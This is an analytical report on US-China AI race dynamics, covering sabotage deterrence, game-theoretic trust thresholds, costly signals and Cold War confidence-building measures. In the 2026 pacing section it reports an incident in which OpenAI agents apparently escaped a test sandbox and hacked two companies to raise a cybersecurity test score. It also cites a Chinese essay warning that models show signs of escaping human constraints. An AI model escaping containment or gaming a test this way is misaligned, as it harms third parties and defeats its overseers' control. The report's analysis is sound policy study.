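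Defenders of MAIM reply that a short delay can mean a large difference in ability. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years at the old pace. Governments may also act on a fear that turns out to be wrong. Patell and Guest observe that an adversary may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy other states' independence. If Chinese leaders thought each of these had a 50 per cent chance of being true, assuming the previous ones were, they would see about a 12 per cent risk of the worst outcome, which might justify a lot of spying but not a war.

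The more decisive a lead in AI would be, the stronger a rival's reason to sabotage the leader, but also the stronger the leader's reason to press on. If a lead would not be decisive, rivals have no need to threaten each other's data centres. Mazarr finds no sign so far that either government sees a decisive defeat approaching, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

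### A mistaken alarm

In a hypothetical case, an American company begins its largest training run yet, for a model that will write software and answer customers' questions. The company has tightened security after a recent theft, and its researchers have stopped publishing. AI agents run many of its experiments. Chinese intelligence sees the power consumption and the secrecy, and intercepts a message about agents "taking over the research". It then has to decide whether the project is a bid for dominance.

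Let b be the probability that it is, s the chance that sabotage would stop a real bid, and e the chance that sabotage would lead to war. If Chinese leaders considered war and American domination equally bad, sabotage would make sense to them when

b × s > e

With s at 50 per cent and e at 10 per cent, the leaders should act only if b is above 20 per cent. Suppose they believe that one large training run in 50 is a bid for dominance, and that the warning signs appear in 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of ordinary runs. The signs then raise b to about 16 per cent, so the leaders wait. If a crisis over Taiwan made them think that one run in 20 was a bid, the same signs would raise b to 32 per cent, and they would attack, although the company had done nothing different. The crisis should also make them more afraid of escalation, but leaders who already expect a war may give that risk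 little weight.

Chinese hackers now corrupt the training run, hoping that the engineers will blame a bug, but the engineers find the intrusion. American officials cannot tell whether the hackers came to steal the model, sabotage it or prepare an attack on the power grid, so they move the project to a guarded military site and put the government in charge. To Beijing this looks like proof that it was right, and by then it may be, because its attack has turned a commercial product into a secret state project. AI Frontiers describes the reverse case, in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud-computing service and Americans mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

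The mistake would be much less likely if Chinese officials had a better way to check. Suppose an agreed inspection still caught 90 per cent of real bids but wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of ordinary runs. Even during the Taiwan crisis, the chance that a run that passed inspection was a bid would be about half of one per cent, far too low to justify an attack. The company would have a good reason to let the inspectors in, provided they could inspect the run without stealing the model.

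### Threats, limits and openness

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM would work better with inspections. They say its minimal forms need no new treaty, while more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They also think the threat has to come before inspections, because governments will not open their most valuable projects to a rival without a strong reason. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs its rival's openness to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to produce that openness.

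Spies and satellites already reveal some information about rival AI programmes, and governments could begin by agreeing on things that are relatively easy to count, such as chips and large data centres. Pressure and negotiation together can produce intrusive inspections, as they did with the INF Treaty. But NATO applied pressure by deploying missiles, which did the Soviet Union no physical harm. A government whose laboratories are under attack will be more inclined to hide them than to let the attacker inspect them.

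MAIM also differs from an earlier proposal in which agreement would come before the threat of force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on advanced AI, with signatories willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. They would be enforcing a rule that many governments had accepted and published, whereas under the minimal form of MAIM each state would decide for itself what its rival may build.

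That minimal form is far from common security, because each state seeks safety by keeping its rival's project in danger. Like the ABM Treaty, it requires both sides to remain vulnerable. But under the treaty each side could avoid retaliation by not attacking, whereas under MAIM a country could suffer sabotage because of a rival's mistake. Adding agreed limits and inspections would bring the scheme much closer to common security, since each side could then prove its innocence and would want the other to be able to see it. Palme's followers would still object to enforcing the limits by attack.

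Several researchers at RAND would drop the threat altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while improving their intelligence gathering, keeping up in AI and making their societies harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Both proposals borrow from the idea of a secure second strike in nuclear strategy.

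The analogy between hidden submarines and well-protected AI projects is limited, because a protected project may bring its owner closer to victory every month, while a hidden submarine does not. If leads in AI are small and temporary, this difference hardly matters, and resilience is clearly better than a standing threat of sabotage. If a lead could be decisive, protecting every project would make sabotage harder without making rivals any less afraid, and they would have more need for limits that both sides could check.

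## Mutual restraint in AI development as a problem of trust

A government that could protect its AI projects from every rival would still have to decide whether it wanted to win the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because it endangers the winner as well as the loser. The title refers to calls for an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended such a programme in November 2024.

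Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that supporters of racing make themselves. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A decisive advantage would have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it.
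2. The advantage would have to come from a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump leaves developers little time to learn how to control the system.
3. A system that could overpower other states could also overpower the institutions of the state that built it, so the few people in charge of it could seize power at home.
4. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody races, and should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

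Supporters of racing might hope to avoid the war in the first step. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to do so and think none works. If the rival has not understood what superintelligence means, there is nobody to race against. Keeping the project secret is unrealistic because it would need enormous data centres. A rival that thinks it can win may not attack, but then the race is so close that nobody can spare time for safety. These three cases leave out a rival that is losing but does not dare to attack a nuclear power.

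The second step is harder for supporters of racing to reject, because it follows from their own premise. Katzke and Futerman argue that a loss of control is more likely, and more harmful, if superintelligence is as powerful as the case for racing requires. They take no position on how likely it is overall.

*Against racing to AGI* also argues that speed makes the problem worse by making safety research less effective. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field.) If racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing whether models are dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer who cannot stop without falling behind. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced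 models to study, and that those models can do some of the research. This is a fair point about technical problems, but such models do not help a parliament pass a law or two governments negotiate a treaty any sooner.

### A worked example

Suppose that for each of two states, winning the race is worth 10, shared restraint 6, losing −10, and a catastrophe that ruins both −30. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if one state races, and s the risk if both do. A lone racer wins unless there is a catastrophe, and two racers have equal chances of winning. A state's expected payoffs are:

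- both hold back: 6
- only this state races: 10 × (1 − r) − 30 × r, or 10 − 40r
- both race: −30s, because the equal chances of winning and losing cancel out
- only the rival races: −10 × (1 − r) − 30 × r, or −10 − 20r

If its rival is restrained, a state does better by also showing restraint once r exceeds 10 per cent, because the payoff from racing, 10 − 40r, then falls below the 6 it gets from restraint. When r is below 10 per cent, the two states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each races even if it is certain that the other will not. Above that level they are in a Stag Hunt, and the trust threshold, which is the lowest confidence in the rival's restraint that makes a state's own restraint worthwhile, falls below 100 per cent.

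| | Risk of 12% with one racer, 15% with two | Risk of 30% with one racer, 35% with two |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Only this state races | 5.2 | −2 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| Only the rival races | −12.4 | −16 |
| Trust threshold | 91% | 41% |

A shared danger makes cooperation possible, but to achieve it the two states still need trust or a way to check on each other. In the first column, a government that was 85 per cent sure of its rival's restraint would still race. If the rival reasoned the same way, both would end up with −4.5 instead of 6. In the second column, a government would hold back even if it thought its rival slightly more likely to race than not.

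Katzke and Futerman give a similar case in which the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A state concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent, so it would need to be more than 90 per cent confident that China would not build one.

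Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more, and argues that they will race because they share the danger but not the prize. That is right if each is sure that the other will race. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent whether one state races or both do. If the rival races, racing yields −15 and holding back yields −20. If the rival holds back, racing yields −10 and holding back yields 6. Each state would therefore do better to hold back if it saw more than about a 24 per cent chance that the other would too.

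### What the published models assume

*Against racing to AGI* turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into the Stag Hunt in three steps, each of which changes one payoff. The table adds the trust threshold that each set of payoffs implies and, for comparison, the payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
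| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

The paper warns that only the order of its numbers matters. That order determines whether cooperation is possible, but how much trust cooperation requires depends on the sizes of the numbers, which nobody has measured.

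Katzke and Futerman argue that states need less trust as the gap widens between the outcome in which both hold back and the one in which both race, and that checks on compliance could therefore be far from perfect. This is true if shared restraint becomes more valuable and nothing else changes, but not in general. In the first column of the worked example, the gap is large, at 10.5 points, but the trust threshold is still 91 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how much a state would lose by racing alone, which in that case is only 0.8 points. Evidence that a race would be terrible for everyone is therefore less useful than evidence that even an unopposed winner would be in danger.

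The two papers also differ on how much the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman grant throughout that winning brings a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* grants this at first but later doubts it, partly because domination may require being many steps ahead of a rival rather than one, and rivals can steal models. A smaller prize would also reduce the fear of losing. If winning is worth 7 and losing −5, with risks of 12 and 15 per cent, the threshold falls from 91 to about 56 per cent.

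Katzke and Futerman think rational states would need hardly any enforcement, because none would want to break the agreement while the others kept it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that strong penalties, such as severe economic sanctions, may be necessary. It takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but argues that no rival's racing is certain. A state that races because it fears its rival will race makes that outcome more likely.

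Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. But each state can choose only its own restraint, and whether that is rational depends on what the other state does. The sequel, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that governments can constrain, verify and audit frontier development (work on the most advanced models), a premise that the conclusion in Part I needs.

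Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND are more pessimistic. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, they find that in most realistic versions of their model, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, because the advantage outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. In their worked example, this holds when that risk is below 10 per cent. They also find that without verification, cooperation can fail even when the danger far exceeds the advantage, which is consistent with the 91 per cent threshold. The two camps therefore agree on most of the game theory and disagree mainly about the size of the risk.

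In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but that a game with only one round ends in mutual sabotage. Companies release new models every few months, so the real competition has many rounds, and repetition usually helps cooperation. It helps less if one side could win decisively, because the winner would not have to fear punishment in the next round.

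### Leaders who disagree about the danger

The example gave both governments the same estimate of the risk, but their estimates would probably differ. A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent expects 8 from racing alone and 6 from shared restraint, so it races whatever its rival does. If a rival that puts the risk at 30 per cent knows this, it will race too, because holding back alone is worse. Restraint therefore depends on the less worried government, and on what each thinks the other believes.

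Uncertainty about the risk is less of an obstacle. A leader who thinks the risk of disaster is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 30 per cent should act on the average, 16 per cent, which is above the level at which racing alone stops being worthwhile. Such a leader has reason to hold back even without being convinced that superintelligence would be disastrous, as long as they cannot rule it out.

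The evidence available to leaders is mixed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much that would speed up improvements in AI's abilities. An incident in July 2026 changed some minds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paused the company's training and later said that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

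Public incidents of this kind may encourage restraint more than arguments do, because both governments can see them and each knows that the other has seen them. But people can interpret them differently. An official in Beijing could conclude that AI in general is dangerous, or only that OpenAI was careless.

### Rulers who would take the risk

A leader may accept the risk and still want to win. Katzke and Futerman warn that a victorious American project could end American democracy. That should worry Americans, but a ruler who expects to control the system might find the prospect attractive. If such a ruler values winning at 30 instead of 10, racing alone is advantageous until the risk of catastrophe reaches 40 per cent.

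Others would value the outcomes very differently. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling fears that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind. A leader who thinks like this might give catastrophe a value of −300. If the risk of catastrophe is 12 per cent when only the rival races and 15 per cent when both do, that leader does slightly better by holding back even when the rival is certain to race (−44.8 against −45). Katzke and Futerman's argument requires only that leaders care about their own state's survival, not that they be this selfless.

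That assumption leaves out greedy states, which would expand even if they were safe. If American officials think there is a one-in-four chance that China's leaders would race at any plausible level of risk, their trust in China cannot exceed 75 per cent. That much trust is enough in the second column of the worked example but not in the first. Chinese officials have the same problem when they read American essays about achieving military superiority through AI.

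Reassurance cannot solve this problem, but checks can help if they reveal cheating early and the other side responds by racing. For the ruler who values winning at 30, with risks of 12 and 15 per cent, an undetected race would be worth 22.8, compared with 6 for restraint. If the other side noticed at once and joined in, racing would be worth only 4, so even a greedy state would do better to keep the agreement. A supporter of deterrence could accept this arrangement because it depends on a threat as well as on cooperation.

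### A leader with far more computing power

A state that expects to win has less reason to stop. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but the cause is national. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and even its best chips use more energy for the same work.

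If the United States would win nine races out of ten in the worked example with risks of 30 and 35 per cent, its trust threshold rises from 41 to 57 per cent, while China's falls to about 4 per cent. The country that is behind has little to lose by holding back, since it would probably lose the race anyway. Conversely, an article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest for a powerful military technology is.

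But a lead also gives the leading country time to recover if its rival cheats. If the United States could discover a secret Chinese project and rejoin the race on its old terms in half of all cases, its threshold would drop back to about 40 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with this reasoning, which he attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In this view, America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

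The terms of a deal matter as much as its leader's confidence. Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead and to use export controls to protect their lead in computing power. If an agreement slowed everyone down but left those controls in place, China might reasonably see it as a promise to remain second. With a risk of 12 per cent, China would race if it valued such an agreement at less than 5.2, however much it trusted the United States. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China would refuse to be permanently second, and that the United States should use a threat he calls throttling to encourage a mutual deal.

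Pressure may bring China to negotiate, but it does not make second place in the AI race any safer. A promise about how the leader will use its AI might make it safer. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries, which would give them less reason to take extreme preventive action. If China could believe this, it would be less afraid of losing the race. But the promise would be hardest to believe when it mattered most, after the United States had gained an advantage that nobody could challenge.

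### Companies and other countries

The models have two players, but several companies are racing within the United States alone. The more rivals a company has, the more it needs to trust each one. If a company has five rivals, and each is independently 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all five will do so is only 59 per cent. To raise that chance to 91 per cent, the company would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each rival.

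Law can reduce the number of parties that have to trust one another. If every American laboratory has to obey the same rule, none has to fear that another will gain by ignoring it, and China has to judge one government instead of several companies. Companies cannot always make such rules themselves, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Amodei notes in his September 2026 essay that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Nevertheless, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

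Other countries are a smaller problem for now. Katzke and Futerman think that only rich states with laboratories, data centres and chip factories could afford a superintelligence project, and that outside the American alliance only China could compete. Cheaper training methods would bring in more competitors, so restraint between the two sides may be easier to arrange now than later.

### The debate over pacing in 2026

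*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed when it appeared in July, notes that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. This modest request suits the trust problem well because a government can support it without first agreeing on the size of the risk.

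Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two would be valuable now, because current models show many of the faults that safety researchers need to study. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies then coordinate their pace, and that democracies seek whatever agreements with authoritarian governments they can verify.

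*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. One speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

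His plan therefore differs from the mutual restraint that Katzke and Futerman want. Under it, the United States would move more carefully while staying ahead. The plan is easier to start because it doesn't need China's agreement, but it leaves China's reasons for racing largely in place. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the September proposal.

Critics attacked Amodei from opposite directions. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that companies shape to serve themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and wants regulation, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race. Mowshowitz, who wants stronger safety measures,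 complains that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence by doing so itself.

A rule can be sound even if it benefits the company proposing it, and several of Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic too. But Sacks's suspicion resembles China's. Whoever is behind has reason to ask whether slowing down would make everyone safer or mainly preserve the leader's position. Outside evaluators and limits that apply equally to the leader would address part of that concern.

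University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in making the race safer even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own development. This approach would suit measures that help both sides whatever the other does, such as preventing accidents, but it would not be enough if the speed of the race were itself the main danger. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and brakes that the parties could enforce. Under her proposal, each side would need confidence in the checks rather than in its rival's intentions.

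The Chinese debate is harder to follow from outside, but in November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

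If Xi and his colleagues share this view, they may consider the risk high enough to make racing unattractive even against a restrained rival. The essay is weak evidence that they do, because a government that only wanted to slow its competitor could publish the same essay. American officials would learn more from a Chinese decision to delay a powerful model or let foreigners see how it was trained.

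## Signals, hotlines and pledges between rivals

A government planning an attack can publish the same peaceful essay as one that only wants to be safe, so a rival learns little from reading it. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. To show that it means no harm, a state has to do something that a state planning an attack would be unwilling to copy.

### Gestures that an attacker would not copy

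The American political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and applied it to the end of the Cold War. Suppose being trusted is worth 4 to a state, perhaps because its rival would then cut its own forces. A security seeker loses 2 by making a certain gesture, but a would-be attacker loses 6 because it gives up weapons it planned to use. Once the value of trust is included, the security seeker gains 2 overall and makes the gesture, while the attacker would lose 2 overall and does not. A rival that sees the gesture therefore knows it is dealing with a security seeker.

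A gesture can also be too cheap or too expensive to be informative, as the table shows.

| Cost to a security seeker | Cost to a would-be attacker | Who makes the gesture | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Both | Nothing |
| 2 | 6 | Only the security seeker | The state is a security seeker |
| 5 | 9 | Neither | Nothing |

In the bottom row, a peaceful state does nothing because the gesture would leave it too exposed. A rival should therefore not treat the lack of a large concession as proof of bad intentions.

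The example assumes that trust is worth the same to both states, but it is probably worth more to an attacker, since a trusting victim is easier to surprise. If the attacker gains 7 from being trusted and loses 6 by making the gesture, it still comes out 1 ahead, so it will make the gesture too. The most convincing gestures therefore reduce a state's ability to attack. The cuts Gorbachev announced in December 1988 included six tank divisions based in Eastern Europe and units trained to cross rivers under fire. The Soviet Union could defend itself without them, but it would have wanted them for an invasion of West Germany. Kydd counts these cuts among the signals that won Western trust.

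Real gestures rarely prove that a state is a security seeker, because governments also make them to save money or please voters. A rival can still estimate how much more likely a security seeker would be than a greedy state to make the gesture. In the less dangerous of the two AI races worked through earlier, a state needed to be 91 per cent confident of its rival's restraint. If it starts at 50 per cent, it needs to see a gesture that a security seeker would be about ten times as likely as a greedy state to make. If it starts at 80 per cent, two and a half times is enough.

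The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a more gradual approach, called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state announces a series of small conciliatory steps, carries them out on schedule without bargaining over them first, and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. The steps should be easy to check, and none may weaken the state's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. If the rival responds in kind, the steps get bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists just enough to restore its position and then continues with the conciliatory steps.

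Small steps can gradually reassure a rival. Suppose a security seeker is one and a half times as likely as a greedy state to take each step. A rival that began 50 per cent confident that it faced a security seeker should be about 92 per cent confident after six steps. But this holds only if each step provides independent evidence. If a greedy state can take the first small step without hurting its plans, it can probably take the next five too, and then six steps are hardly more convincing than one. Osgood's plan is a safe way to begin, but at some point a state has to take a step that would seriously hurt its prospects if it were planning to attack.

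Osgood's supporters often cite the events of 1963. In June President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The sequence fits GRIT well, but the two governments had been discussing a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both of them. Kennedy also gave up little, because the United States had just finished a large series of tests.

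### Which AI gestures are more than talk

A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons fails Kydd's test, because a government that secretly meant to automate its launch decisions could sign the same pledge, and outsiders could hardly tell the difference. The pledge can still help if both governments already want the same thing, just as two drivers who want to avoid a crash benefit from agreeing which side of the road to use. If neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, officials on both sides can cite the pledge when a contractor proposes automating launch decisions to save the president a few minutes.

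Colin Kahl, a former American defence official, listed several possible measures in a response to Sisson's essay in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He warned of a "double-distinguishability problem", in which observers cannot easily tell whether an AI cyber tool is civilian or military, and cannot tell from the outside whether a drone or satellite contains AI. A state could therefore make a real sacrifice without its rival noticing. The table compares some of Kahl's measures with others from this report.

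| Gesture | What a would-be attacker would lose | What the rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pledging human control over nuclear use | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Agreeing on a list of AI failures and definitions | Nothing | The list itself |
| Giving notice of exercises with drone swarms | A way to disguise an attack as an exercise | Whether large exercises match the notices |
| Reporting software flaws for repair | The use of those flaws as weapons | Flaws reported, but not flaws kept secret |
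| Basing drones far from the rival | Surprise, because the drones must move first | Known bases, but not hidden drones |
| Delaying a powerful model | Part of its lead | Public release, but not secret use |

Announcing exercises in advance and basing forces far from a rival come closest to showing that a state does not plan to attack, because a defender gives up little by doing so and an attacker gives up surprise. Reporting software flaws to the rival is a more ambiguous signal. A state that only wants security loses some chances to spy, while an attacker loses ways into the rival's power grid, but an attacker could report minor flaws and keep the best ones. A report would be most convincing if the rival had already found the same flaw and knew how much damage it could do.

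Sharing safety research is useful but reveals little about a state's intentions. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States and China to declare jointly that advances in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and control are a public good that researchers should share openly. But a state seeking dominance would also want its AI systems to obey it, so it could publish this research and keep racing. Sharing is still worthwhile because both countries would gain from safer systems.

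### Four Cold War measures

Governments have more experience with confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps against which Lonergan judges the new US-China arrangements. These measures help rivals understand and talk to each other, usually without changing their military forces.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination, because written messages are less likely to be mistranslated and give leaders time to think. In the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders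 would not mistake them for an attack.

Leaders could still lie over the hotline. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter used it to protest, and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter did not believe him. The hotline worked best when the sender had a reason to tell the truth and the receiver could partly check the message, as in 1967, when Washington used it to explain the movements of American aircraft in the Mediterranean.

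American and Soviet naval forces used to harass each other by sailing dangerously close, aiming guns and flying low over ships. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which set rules against mock attacks and other dangerous manoeuvres, and their navies began meeting every year to review complaints. The US navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that incidents were much rarer than in the 1960s. The agreement had no penalties, but each captain could see at once whether the other was keeping the rules, and each wanted to avoid a collision.

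The agreement covered only the high seas and did not settle disputes over territorial waters. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. China and the United States have a similar dispute over the South China Sea, so rules for drones would have to apply wherever the two sides' drones meet, without deciding who owns the water.

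Under the **1986 Stockholm rules**, 35 states agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers to those with at least 17,000 troops. Each state could also demand to inspect another's military activities on site, although no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. In *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe*, Lundin (2019), a Swedish diplomat who followed the talks, calls on-site inspection a breakthrough. Three inspections a year could not prevent a surprise attack, but accepting them suggested that a state meant to keep its word.

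Lundin also shows how much a state can have to lose from openness. The Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, told Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov that exchanging information would expose NATO's aggressive plans. Ogarkov replied by unfolding a map of a recent Warsaw Pact exercise, with arrows running into West Germany and shading where Soviet forces might make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. An army that rehearsed such attacks had a lot to hide, but Ogarkov's stated reason for the plan was that the Soviet Union would not wait for an enemy to attack, as it had in 1941. A frightened state can therefore have as much to lose from openness as a greedy one, which makes reluctance to open up hard to interpret. In 1986 Gorbachev's government had to order its generals to accept inspections.

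Later versions of these rules kept the right to notice and observation, but Russia found ways around them. In 2017 it announced that an exercise would involve 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 that then required observers. In February 2022 Ukraine used the rules to ask why Russian troops were massing near its border, and Russia did not answer. The rules could not stop the invasion, but Russia's silence was a warning, because a government with innocent plans would have had little reason to refuse an explanation.

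**The 1991 nuclear withdrawals.** On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced, without waiting for a treaty, that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its surface ships. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar steps. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons, the closest any governments have come to carrying out Osgood's plan on a large scale.

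The circumstances were unusually favourable. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so American nuclear artillery in Germany had lost most of its purpose, and a failed coup in Moscow that August had made both governments worry about who would control Soviet weapons. The withdrawals were effective because they were fast, but that speed also left them hard to verify. The two governments agreed on no inspections, and when American officials later accused Russia of breaking some of its promises, outsiders had no good way to settle the matter.

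It is hard to say how much these measures helped end the Cold War. Lundin advises "extreme caution" about causes and notes that much of the disarmament that followed was unilateral. Better relations may have led to the Stockholm rules as much as the rules improved relations. The case for the hotline and the naval agreement is stronger because each dealt with a specific danger, and both governments kept using them when relations were poor.

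### Summits and United Nations votes

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. They did not define human control or mention early warning, and they created no way to check compliance. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed that Trump and Xi extend the pledge to other nuclear powers and have officials work out how to implement and verify it. France and Britain had already made similar statements.

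Broader talks on military AI had begun the previous year, when the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on its responsible use. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, 61 governments endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In February 2026, at the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

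*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) treats human control as an emerging norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave. Votes in the UN General Assembly give some support to this view, although its resolutions are not binding.

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (December 2023) | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| AI in the military domain (December 2024) | 159 | 2 | 5 |
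| AI in nuclear command (December 2025) | 118 | 9 | 44 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions, while the United States supported the first two and opposed the third. Support fell as the subject came closer to nuclear weapons, and the governments that would have to change their behaviour were the most reluctant. Nuclear powers dislike letting other states set rules for their command systems, so a country may vote against the nuclear resolution without wanting machines to launch missiles. Such votes still make the United Nations less likely to produce the rules.

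Perry World House considers AI in nuclear systems one of the more promising areas for cooperation. Because armed forces adopt AI slowly, a rule agreed now could influence how they use it. Many AI testing standards come from private companies and are already public, so negotiators could refer to them without revealing secret programmes. Cooperation does seem promising among small groups of nuclear powers, even if the General Assembly is too large a forum for it.

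### Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. At the summit, the two leaders created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was to take place by November.

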